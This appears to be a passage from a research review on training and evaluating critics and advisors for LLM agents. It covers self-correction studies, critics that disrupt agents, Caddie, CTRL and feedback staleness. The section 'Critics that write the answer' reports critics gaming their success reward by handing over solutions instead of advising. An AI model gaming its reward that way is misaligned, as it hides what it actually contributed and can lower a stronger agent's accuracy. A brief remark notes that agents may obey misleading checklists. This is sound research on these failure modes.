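A simple fix is to measure the unadvised score once, before the advisor starts, and use it as a fixed baseline. If it was 60%, teaching gets 15 points and handing over answers gets 10, so the better advisor gets the larger reward. But an advisor that got the agent to 75% by handing over answers would get the same reward as the teacher, even if the agent was helpless without it. Rewarding only the unadvised score would give the advisor no reason to help with a problem that the agent can't learn to solve. Rewarding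 the average of the advised and unadvised scores would give teaching 72.5 and handing over answers 60, and the advisor would have a reason both to help now and to leave the agent more capable.

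## Experiments: does adding a critic raise an agent's success rate?

When experiments added a critic to a frozen agent, the agent's success rate fell by more than 30 points in some and rose by more than 40 in others. Unlike the advisors in two other systems, Caddie and Advisor Models, these critics were not trained on how their feedback affects the agent.

### Agents that review their own answers

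In the earliest experiments, the agent was its own critic. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested several models by having them answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The wrong options on that test often sound relevant, so asking a model to look for problems with its answer may be enough to make it switch to a wrong one.

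Earlier papers, including Reflexion, had reported gains from the same kind of loop. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the agent could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K under that rule, but the rule requires already knowing the correct answers, which would make the agent unnecessary.

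The gain reported for Self-Refine on one writing task came from its feedback instructions, which described the task better than the instructions for the first draft did. When Huang and colleagues put the missing information in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether the critic's verdict matters more than its comments. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle with exact solutions, 100 of each, and up to 15 rounds per puzzle. The critic was either GPT-4 itself or a sound verifier, a program that accepts every correct solution and no incorrect one. In some runs the program identified the first error, and in others it reported only that the answer was wrong. In a final version, GPT-4 got no feedback and received just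 the original question, up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | 15 fresh attempts, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

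GPT-4 was a very poor critic of graph colourings, rejecting 113 of 118 correct ones in a separate test, so the loop kept replacing right answers with worse ones. With the program as critic, GPT-4's success rate rose on every puzzle, and on three of the four it made little difference whether the program also told GPT-4 what was wrong. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a reliable check. Blocksworld, which asks for a plan to stack blocks in a given order, fits that conclusion less well. GPT-4 reached 87% on it when told the first error, but 60% when told only that it was wrong. This is closer to the finding in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) that models can often fix a mistake once someone shows them where it is.

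Models can sometimes correct themselves without outside feedback. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in 29 open-weight models. Reviewing their own answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a set of yes/no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. One coding model gained 27.6 points on the causal test.

Some of the large gains may be due more to a weak first attempt than to the review. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but models of that size usually score far above 17.4% to begin with. Zhang's settings varied between models, and at least one run limited answers to 256 tokens (short chunks of text), so a second pass may sometimes just finish an answer that got cut off. The review fixed 381 of Llama's wrong answers but also turned 44 of its 230 correct answers into wrong ones.

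### An accurate critic that makes the agent worse

Self-correction fails partly because models are poor judges of their own answers. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a more accurate critic and found that it usually made agents perform worse.

They trained a small model as a critic to read an agent's run so far and predict whether it would end in failure. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher chance of failure to a random moment from a failed run than to a random moment from a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

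The critic intervened whenever it put the chance of failure above 60%, up to three times per task. Under *rollback*, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. Under *warning*, the system kept the action but told the agent that the critic predicted failure and that it should reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, running each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with *calibrated* ones, which they had rescaled to correct for overconfidence.

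They tried all four on three agents and three benchmarks: 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts; 30 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and other tools; and 202 simulated household chores from ALFWorld. These are the success rates from the full runs, averaged over repeated runs:

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
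| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No variant beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail, the critic helped a little.

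### When feedback helps: recovery against disruption

In theory, as shown earlier, the same critic can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one. To find the break-even point from outcomes alone, sort $N$ tasks by how the agent does with and without the critic:

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | $A$ | $C$ |
| **Succeeds alone** | $B$ | $D$ |

The critic recovers $C$ tasks and disrupts $B$, so the success rate changes by $(C-B)/N$. Let $p = (A+C)/N$ be the agent's failure rate without the critic. Let $r = C/(A+C)$ be the share of those failures that the critic recovers, and $d = B/(B+D)$ the share of successes that it disrupts. Both rates now have their own denominators, rather than being shares of all tasks, and $p$ now stands for failure rather than success. Then

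$$\frac{C-B}{N} = \frac{A+C}{N}\cdot\frac{C}{A+C} \;-\; \frac{B+D}{N}\cdot\frac{B}{B+D} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $p\,(r+d) > d$, so feedback helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating the three numbers in a small pilot before switching a critic on. Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks and Qwen-3-8B, and gave $p \approx 0.89$, $r \approx 0.12$ and $d \approx 0.56$. The threshold is therefore $0.56/0.68 \approx 0.82$. The agent failed more often than that, so the critic should help, and the formula predicts a gain of

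$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$$

or about 4.5 points. This critic ruined more than half of the agent's successes and was still worth having, because there were so few successes to ruin.

Rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot. In the full run on 202 tasks, rollback gained about 2 points, and the best variant, the uncalibrated warning, gained 2.8. The pilot got the direction of the effect right, but the evidence is weak. With a success rate of about 11%, the agent solves only about five of the 50 tasks per run, so the estimate of $d$ is based on very few cases. If $r$ had been 7% instead of 12%, the threshold would have risen to 0.89 and the predicted gain would have disappeared. Vasudev and colleagues treat the 2.8 points as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate.

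The harm is much less in doubt. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to about 38% with the critic. The critic must therefore have disrupted at least 40% of the tasks MiniMax would have solved, and more if it recovered any of the others. The main symptom was unanswered questions, which rose from 3.3% without the critic to 46.1% with it because the agent used up its allotted steps on retries.

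The same thing happened to Qwen on a question about which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. On its own, the agent immediately gave the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. With the critic, it got an objection at the first step and began a search. The search triggered another objection, and the agent eventually ran out of steps. In the high-success benchmarks, every disruption Vasudev and colleagues traced began with a task the agent would have solved in its first step or two.

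An AUROC of 0.94 doesn't prevent this, because it measures how well the critic ranks runs, which doesn't determine where to set the cutoff for stepping in. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen would have failed 42 on its own, but the critic used all three of its interventions on 78. Qwen did worse with the critic than alone at every cutoff setting from 0.4 to 0.9.

A control with random interruptions suggests that most of the harm came from interrupting the agent. Qwen scored 57% undisturbed, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interruptions that were about as frequent. So the critic's ability to predict failure added perhaps two points, which could easily be noise. Fuller messages didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

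The formula can't be wrong, since it only counts outcomes, but its usefulness depends on whether rates from a pilot predict later results. Vasudev and colleagues tested that only on ALFWorld, and their pooled figures don't help much with the other benchmarks. For MiniMax, they list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would mean almost no net change. They studied very crude feedback, and a critic that can explain what is wrong and how to fix it might have much better rates.

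### Good feedback that agents don't use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how high the recovery rate could go with nearly perfect feedback. When an agent got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with the full solution where one existed, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The agent had up to ten attempts and stopped as soon as it was right, so the disruption rate was zero by design.

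Jiang and colleagues tested five versions of Llama and Claude, of which Claude 3.7 with extended thinking did best. The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. After ten attempts, even the best agents were below the accuracy an ideal agent would reach by using all of the feedback, by 15% to 25% on competition maths and 3% to 8% on graduate-level science questions. The problem was clearest on multiple-choice questions, where an agent told that its answer is wrong could rule out that option and try another, but models often went back to the same one or two options round after round.

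To check whether poor feedback was to blame, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two Claude models never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the agent's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time on a sample. The 100% figures come from small sets of unsolved problems, so they are probably slightly too high. It is still unknown why the agents failed to use the feedback. Overconfidence, familiarity with the subject and the length of the reasoning did not explain it, and different models got stuck on different questions.

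Still, detailed feedback was much better than a bare verdict. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on the competition maths problems with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the content of criticism barely matters. One difference is that the critic here had a worked solution, while the program in most of Stechly's puzzles could only identify a broken rule.

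Preventing the agent from repeating earlier answers also raised scores, though they stayed below the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues had it generate 25 candidates, removed any it had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. Their agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may change course more readily.

### Feedback the agent could not have produced itself

An agent might fix a mistake on a second try without any feedback, so measuring what feedback adds requires giving the agent a second try both with and without it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made this comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted all accounts instead of only inactive ones. A model then revised the answer once with a short comment of the kind a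 user might type, and once with only a request to improve it.

Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. Pointing out the problem without giving the solution raised the rate by about 6 points, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3. Even without the comment, then, a capable model could find most of these errors on a second reading, so a critic that pointed them out would have got credit for something the agent could do alone.

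Real users' comments made a bigger difference. When a user had complained, Gemini fixed 89% of the issues if it saw the complaint and 70% if it didn't, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53% and 26%. Users often know what they wanted, or have tried the answer and seen it fail, and the model can't learn this by rereading the text. These figures are less certain than those for planted errors because an AI judge decided whether each revision dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was weak (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

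Another AI model may not be able to stand in for the user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real conversations in which Gemini had fixed the issue only with the user's feedback, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the revisions made with and without that feedback. It chose the successful revision just 34% of the time. It seems to have been swayed by style, since the revisions made without feedback tended to polish the wording and layout. The team also found that Gemini 3 Flash judged planted errors less accurately when it couldn't fix them alone (72% correct) than when it could (88%). A critic is therefore likely to be weakest on the mistakes that a similar agent can't fix alone.

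### Spending the same computation on more attempts

A critic uses extra computation, but an agent can also get better results by using that computation to try again. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism calls the model seven times, so if it beats a single attempt, the improvement may come from the criticism or simply from the extra calls. The fair control lets the agent make several independent attempts with the same total computation and then selects one, for example by taking the most common answer.

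Huang and colleagues compared debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote among independent responses. On GSM8K, with nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and the majority vote scored 88.2%. A single attempt scored 76.7%.

In the most careful version of this experiment, *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven methods with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, counting every token each method generated, including the criticism. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) answered questions from two maths benchmarks. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own work.

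On GSM8K, Self-Refine with the largest model scored 88.7% and used 1,374 tokens per question. A single attempt got the same score with 291 tokens. The criticism did no net harm, but voting with the same amount of computation as Self-Refine scored 92.3%, which is 3.6 points higher.

Mirzaei also separated judging from sampling. He generated eight answers and either had the model choose the best or took the most common one. On competition maths, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% when it chose and 69.3% when he took the most common answer. At 7 billion parameters the scores were 71.3% and 72.7%, too close to tell apart, so the penalty for letting the model choose may well disappear in larger models. His test of rewriting showed no such improvement up to 7 billion parameters, but the models that companies now sell as critics are far larger.

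Sometimes the critic accepts the first answer, so nothing is revised. Reflexion retries only if the agent judges its answer to be wrong, and the smallest model judged itself correct on every question. Reflexion with that model scored well for its cost because it made only one attempt per question. *ATLAS* (2026) reports something similar for Self-Refine, which on most questions stopped after one feedback call because the critic accepted the first draft. A study that reports only the final score could easily attribute the first attempt's success to the feedback loop.

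Some papers claim that refinement beats sampling. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) took eight attempts at each maths problem, put each attempt through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then took a vote. With Qwen2.5-1.5B they scored 58.0% on a set of 500 problems, against 29.4% for a vote among eight unrefined attempts. But each round takes three calls to the model, so the refined version makes 104 calls and the plain vote makes eight. Most of the gain also didn't depend on the criticism, since the method still scored 55.6% without the critique step. Mirzaei got 58.0% on 150 of the same problems from eight unrefined attempts by an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family. The question sets and prompts differed, but the match suggests that much of the gain came from repairing an unusually weak starting point.

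The same choice arises for agents that take many steps. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, could improve HotPotQA results by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively. Both calculations assume perfect knowledge, but a real system needs a way to pick the better run. A majority vote works for maths because correct solutions end in the same number, but correct programs rarely match line for line, so an agent that writes code needs a test or a critic to choose between its attempts.

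### Where critics beat extra attempts

Critics help most clearly on a task where they have something definite to check against. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write short programs to call several tools in sequence, such as one that looks up hotels and one that books them. Many mistakes in such programs raise no error message. In one example, the agent tried to exclude hotels with a pool by passing the booking tool a preference it didn't support. The program would have run and returned the wrong result.

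Their critic first reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a checklist. It then marks each item as pass or fail and suggests a repair, for up to five rounds, before the program runs at all. The critic and the agent are the same frozen model in different roles. Averaged over seven models, the success rates on a benchmark called M3ToolEval were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 62% |
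| Best of five attempts, chosen by the model's own rating | 62% |
| Free-form self-criticism (Self-Refine) | 64% |
| Best of five attempts, chosen with the checklist | 69% |
| Running the program and fixing errors | 74% |
| Repair with a generic checklist | 78% |
| Repair with a checklist for the task | 86% |

The important comparison is with the best of five, because both methods used the same kind of checklist. Repair beat selection by 17 points and made fewer calls to the model, since most tasks passed within two rounds. Repair can reach a correct program even when all five attempts would contain the same mistake, as is likely if the agent has misread the documentation.

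The form of the feedback also mattered a lot. Free-form criticism made five of the seven models slightly worse than a single attempt. Using a critic from another company changed little. GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its critic and 85.2% when it critiqued itself. This is some evidence against the worry about shared blind spots, although it covers only one pair of models and three trials. A different model's opinion may matter less when the critic compares a program with a written specification than it does in open-ended review.

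The advantage depends on the task and the documentation. The checklist made no clear difference on a benchmark where most tasks need only one tool call, because there were few connections between tools to get wrong. The critic still helped when the documentation was incomplete, but when LeVine and colleagues put wrong parameter names in it, the agent did better without the checklist. An agent that rewrites a working program to satisfy a mistaken checklist would presumably do the same for a malicious one.

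## Experiments: training a critic on the results of its advice

The critic that Vasudev and colleagues built predicted failures well, but it wasn't trained on what an agent did after an interruption. A more direct approach is to let the agent continue with the advice and reward the critic if the task succeeds. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called Caddie, described in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. Their 4-billion-parameter critic roughly doubled the success rate of an agent of the same size in all three settings where they trained the critic.

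### How Caddie trains a critic

The agent is a frozen model, and only the critic learns. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent starts a task, and the training program pauses it at a random step. For question answering, this is one of the first ten steps.
2. The critic reads the run so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and some advice.
3. The program makes 16 copies of the paused run, adds one critique to each, and lets the agent finish.
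4. Each critique earns a reward of 1 if its copy succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. The program compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the critic's parameters to make the better critiques more likely.

Nobody has to write model critiques or label individual steps as right or wrong. The comparison in the last step uses the *group advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of critique $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes a critique more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

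Say 4 of the 16 copies succeed. Then $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each critique that led to a success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.7$, and each of the other twelve gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.6$. If 12 copies succeed instead, the advantage is about $0.6$ for each success and $-1.7$ for each failure, so the rarer result always has the larger effect. If all 16 copies get the same result, the program discards the group because it doesn't show which advice was better.

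One continuation is a noisy test of a critique because an agent sometimes succeeds after poor advice. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried averaging five continuations per critique. The final results were similar, so they kept the single continuation, which takes less compute, and relied on the noise averaging out over many tasks.

The group advantage compares critiques only with each other. Suppose the agent would have succeeded in 14 of the 16 copies without critiques, and the critiques reduce that to 8. The eight critiques whose copies succeeded still get a positive advantage, although the critic did harm overall. The critic also can't leave the critique blank, because a malformed critique earns −1. Polezhaev and colleagues tried comparing each reward with the agent's success rate without a critique, which would penalise harmful advice directly. That version did well early in training and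 then fell behind. But they compared the versions on only 20 tasks, without error bars, so the idea may still be worth pursuing.

### What the trained critic achieved

Polezhaev and colleagues trained one critic on ALFWorld's simulated household chores and two on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts. In one version of MuSiQue the agent searches 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searches Wikipedia. In the tests, the agent decided when to consult the critic, up to three times per task. The controls were an untrained copy of the same critic and Kimi K3, a far more capable general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the same kind of instructions. These are the success rates for the agent Qwen3-4B:

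| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The untrained Qwen3-4B is the best control, because it is the same model before training. Scores with the trained critic were 24 points higher than with the untrained one when passages were supplied and 29 points higher on ALFWorld, but only 5 points higher with Wikipedia. The untrained critic also used extra computation, so extra calls to a model can't explain the large gains. However, Polezhaev and colleagues did not test whether several independent attempts using the same amount of computation would have done as well. In Mirzaei's experiments, such attempts did better than self-criticism.

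The critic also helped agents that it had never met in training, including much larger ones. These are the results on MuSiQue with supplied passages:

| Agent | No critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

With Wikipedia, the two Qwen agents each gained less than a point, and Kimi K3 gained about 6 points. The scores are a poor measure of the agents' general ability because each agent had to work within 8,192 tokens of text and match a reference answer almost word for word.

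Compared with working alone, Kimi K3 did 8 points worse with another copy of itself as critic and 12 points better with a trained critic that was far less capable. A company could easily make its agent worse by adding the strongest available model as a critic without testing the combination.

The two MuSiQue critics also transferred to other kinds of task. The critic trained with Wikipedia raised both tested agents' average scores on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, and on DeepDive, whose questions require long web searches. The critic trained with supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on DeepDive from 48.8% to 44.5%. This drop may be due to chance, since the test used 64 tasks and the scores have standard errors of 1.6 and 3.2 points. Kimi K3's advice was less predictable. It gave Qwen3.8-27B its best score on the shop tasks, 59.7% compared with 50.3% alone, but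 lowered its score on the airline tasks from 74.4% to 62.5%.

### Why agents need different advice

The most helpful advice depends on the mistakes an agent tends to make. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B often stops before it has enough evidence, and it gained most from advice about what to search for next. The larger Qwen3.8-27B often keeps searching after it has found the answer, and it gained most from advice to stop and answer.

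In one DeepDive run, for example, the agent had to name a paper and had already found the right one when an untrained critic recommended checking a co-author's affiliation. The agent spent its remaining steps on that check and never gave a valid title. In a matching run, the Caddie critic recommended answering with the title, and the agent succeeded. The untrained critic's advice might have been fine for an agent that stops too early.

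This analysis is only suggestive, because the agents chose when to ask and the critic chose what to recommend, so runs that got one kind of advice may have differed from the rest in other ways. It does suggest that Kimi K3 may have been an unreliable critic because it had never received feedback on how these agents respond to advice, whereas the Caddie critic had been trained on thousands of examples. It might also explain the loss on DeepDive. The critic may have learned from an agent that stops too early, and so pushed a better agent to search for too long, but nobody has tested this.

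The effect of a critique also depends on when the agent receives it. In a separate test on MuSiQue with supplied passages, Polezhaev and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B one critique at a fixed step. Its success rate was 21.6% without advice, 17.8% with advice at step 3 and 30.9% with advice from the same critic at step 4, so the advice at step 3 seems to have done harm. They can explain some of these timing effects. In the airline tasks, for instance, a critique at step 2 can stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent may already have committed to it. Other differences between neighbouring steps remain unexplained.

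### Other ways to train a critic

Two other systems reward the critic for what the agent does with its feedback. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Advisor Models, and *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL. Training the critic to imitate a stronger model takes fewer resources. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in Critique-Guided Improvement, and *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it too.

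| System | What the training rewards | When the advice arrives | Where else it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddie | Success of the task after the advice | Mid-task, when the agent asks | Larger agents, and most of the new tasks |
| Advisor Models | The score of the agent's final output | Before the answer, after a first draft, or every five steps | Stronger agents, including other companies' |
| CTRL | Whether the revised program passes its tests | After a complete program | A stronger agent, GPT-4o |
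| Critique-Guided Improvement | Similarity to GPT-4's critiques from successful runs | Before every action | The same agent after fine-tuning, but by less |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Similarity to Claude Opus 4.6's critiques, then a judge's preferences | Every five or ten steps | Six agents and other programming languages |

CTRL gives the clearest evidence on what outcome training adds to imitation, because Xie and colleagues measured their critic after each stage. They first had a model write critiques with hints from test results, and trained the critic to produce similar critiques without the hints. They then rewarded the critic whenever the agent's revised program passed every test. The agent was a frozen copy of the model that the critic started from. On a set of competitive programming problems, the results after one revision were:

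| Feedback | Solved | Recovered | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Critic after imitation | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Critic after outcome training | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Imitation made the critic more active, but its feedback broke almost as many programs as it fixed. Nearly two thirds of the gain from outcome training came from breaking fewer programs. In that stage, the critic's score for telling correct programs from incorrect ones rose only from 68.6 to 69.1 out of 100, which is further evidence that judging work and improving it are separate skills. Two more rounds of feedback raised the share of solved problems to 15.2%.

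Advisor Models, by Asawa and colleagues, is the work most similar to Caddie. It trains a small advisor on whole tasks, while Caddie compares pieces of advice given at the same moment in the same run. In one experiment, a model had to work out people's taxes from the official instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. With the same trained advisor and no further training, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 cases, so this gain is equivalent to fewer than five more correct answers.

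An advisor needs to know something useful that the agent does not. In another experiment, Asawa and colleagues invented users who each wanted reviews of a certain length, and told neither the advisor nor the agent the lengths. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for a user who wanted ten. After training only on a score for length, it recommended eight to ten. By contrast, advice did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results on a standard set of maths problems, where the advisor probably knew little that the agent did not.

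Training the agent directly, when developers can do so, usually works a little better than training an advisor. In Asawa and colleagues' experiments on translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written texts, direct training raised the agent's score from 31.2 to 42.4. Training an advisor raised it to 39.0, about 70% of that gain. Polezhaev and colleagues found a smaller difference on MuSiQue, with 49.7% for direct training and 46.9% for the critic. An advisor is therefore most useful for commercial models whose parameters the customer can't access. Such models may also need instructions that encourage them to consult it. When Asawa and colleagues let frontier models decide when to consult the advisor, the models rarely did, whereas the instructions in Polezhaev and colleagues' experiments strongly encouraged asking.

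The two systems that imitate a stronger model also had large reported gains. In Yang and colleagues' Critique-Guided Improvement, an 8-billion-parameter critic comments on five candidate actions before every step. It raised an untrained agent's average score on three simulated environments from 12.7 to 61.4, compared with 32.3 when GPT-4o was the critic. The researchers took the training tasks for one environment, ScienceWorld, from that benchmark's test set, and overlap with the tasks they scored may have inflated the gain there. The critic raised the score of an agent already fine-tuned on expert runs by much less, from 51.7 to 62.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned agents are worse at using critiques, but this agent also had less room to improve.

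Gandhi and colleagues trained small critics for coding agents and tested them on 500 real software problems. All six agents improved, by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Training clearly mattered for GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 20.4% of the problems alone, 16.8% with an untrained critic and 34.8% with a trained one. For GLM-4.7-Flash, which gained the most, some of the improvement came from getting it to finish. The share of its runs that ended with a submission rose from 36% to 83%, and the critic's messages included a reminder to submit when steps were running out. Even an untrained critic raised this agent's success rate from 21.6% to 29.8%. Gandhi and colleagues report the better of two advice schedules for each combination, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

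So imitating a strong enough teacher can work without an outcome reward. CTRL's results suggest outcome training is still worth adding, particularly to reduce the harm a critic does.

### Critics that write the answer

If a critic's reward depends only on the agent's success, the critic may do best by solving the task itself. Polezhaev and colleagues tried Caddie on maths problems, and after a few hundred training steps the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to follow.

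An agent might solve a problem 60% of the time after a useful hint. If the critic instead writes a full solution that is right 80% of the time, and the agent always copies it, the critic's average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Writing solutions earns more reward whenever the critic is more likely to be right than the agent is after a hint. A correct solution that the agent always copies earns the maximum reward, so no hint can earn more. The incentive to write solutions grows during training as the critic gets better at solving the problems.

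A critic like this could harm a stronger agent. Developers often train a critic with a cheap agent and then use it with an expensive one, as Asawa and colleagues did. If the expensive agent would be right 90% of the time on its own but copies the critic's solutions, its accuracy drops to 80%. The critic has learned to do the task but may have learned little about advising. It resembles the advisor in the theory section that hands over answers and leaves the agent dependent on it.

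Polezhaev and colleagues recommend Caddie for tasks where the agent still has to gather information, because the critic can't write an answer that depends on evidence nobody has found yet. This only reduces the problem. In the DeepDive example above, the critic gave the agent the exact title to return, although its general instructions were to advise without completing the task. That was good advice, since the agent had already found the title, but it shows that a late hint can be almost the same as an answer. CTRL's programming problems are self-contained, so its critic had the same incentive to write solutions as the one in the maths experiment. CTRL's critic also helped GPT-4o, which is some evidence that it learned more than how to write solutions.

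Gandhi and colleagues call this behaviour "backseat driving" and measured it in an untrained critic, Claude Opus 4.6. The agent, Qwen3-32B, solved 26.8% of the software problems when they told Opus to give only general guidance, and 40.6% when they allowed detailed suggestions. In a sample of 50 problems, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final code from Opus on 23 problems with detailed advice and on one with general advice. Copying worked because Opus is a much better programmer than the agent, but it failed when Opus listed several possible fixes and the agent picked a bad one.

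Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics only on general guidance because the critics are smaller than the agents they advise. The 8-billion-parameter critic did slightly better with this training than with training on detailed critiques, but the difference was three problems out of 500 for one agent and six for the other, which is too small to show which kind of training is better.

Researchers can't tell from the overall success rate whether a critic is giving good advice or solving the task itself and passing on the answer. To find out, they can check how much of the final answer the agent copied from the critic, or pair the critic with an agent that is better at the task than the critic is. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that Asawa and colleagues ran a maths experiment with the same incentive and did not report whether their advisor had begun to write solutions.

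### When feedback goes stale

A critic that learns an agent's weaknesses can lose its value when the agent improves. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, then froze it and tested it with two critics. With supplied passages, the results were:

| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Retrained agent alone | 49.7% |
| With the critic trained on the original agent | 51.7% |
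| With a new critic trained on the retrained agent | 63.6% |

The old critic had added 25 points to the original agent's score but added only 2 to the retrained agent's. The new critic added 14, so the retrained agent could still benefit from a critic. With Wikipedia, the old critic did slightly better than the new one (24.4% against 23.4%), but the new critic had trained only with supplied passages. Staleness therefore seems to be a problem whose size varies a good deal with the task.

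Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, try to avoid the problem by training the agent and the critic together, in a system called ECHO. The agent attempts a task and gets an official score. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again with each one. The agent's reward is its new score, and the critic's reward depends on the improvement from the old score $s_o$ to the new score $s_r$:

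$$r = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}\right)$$

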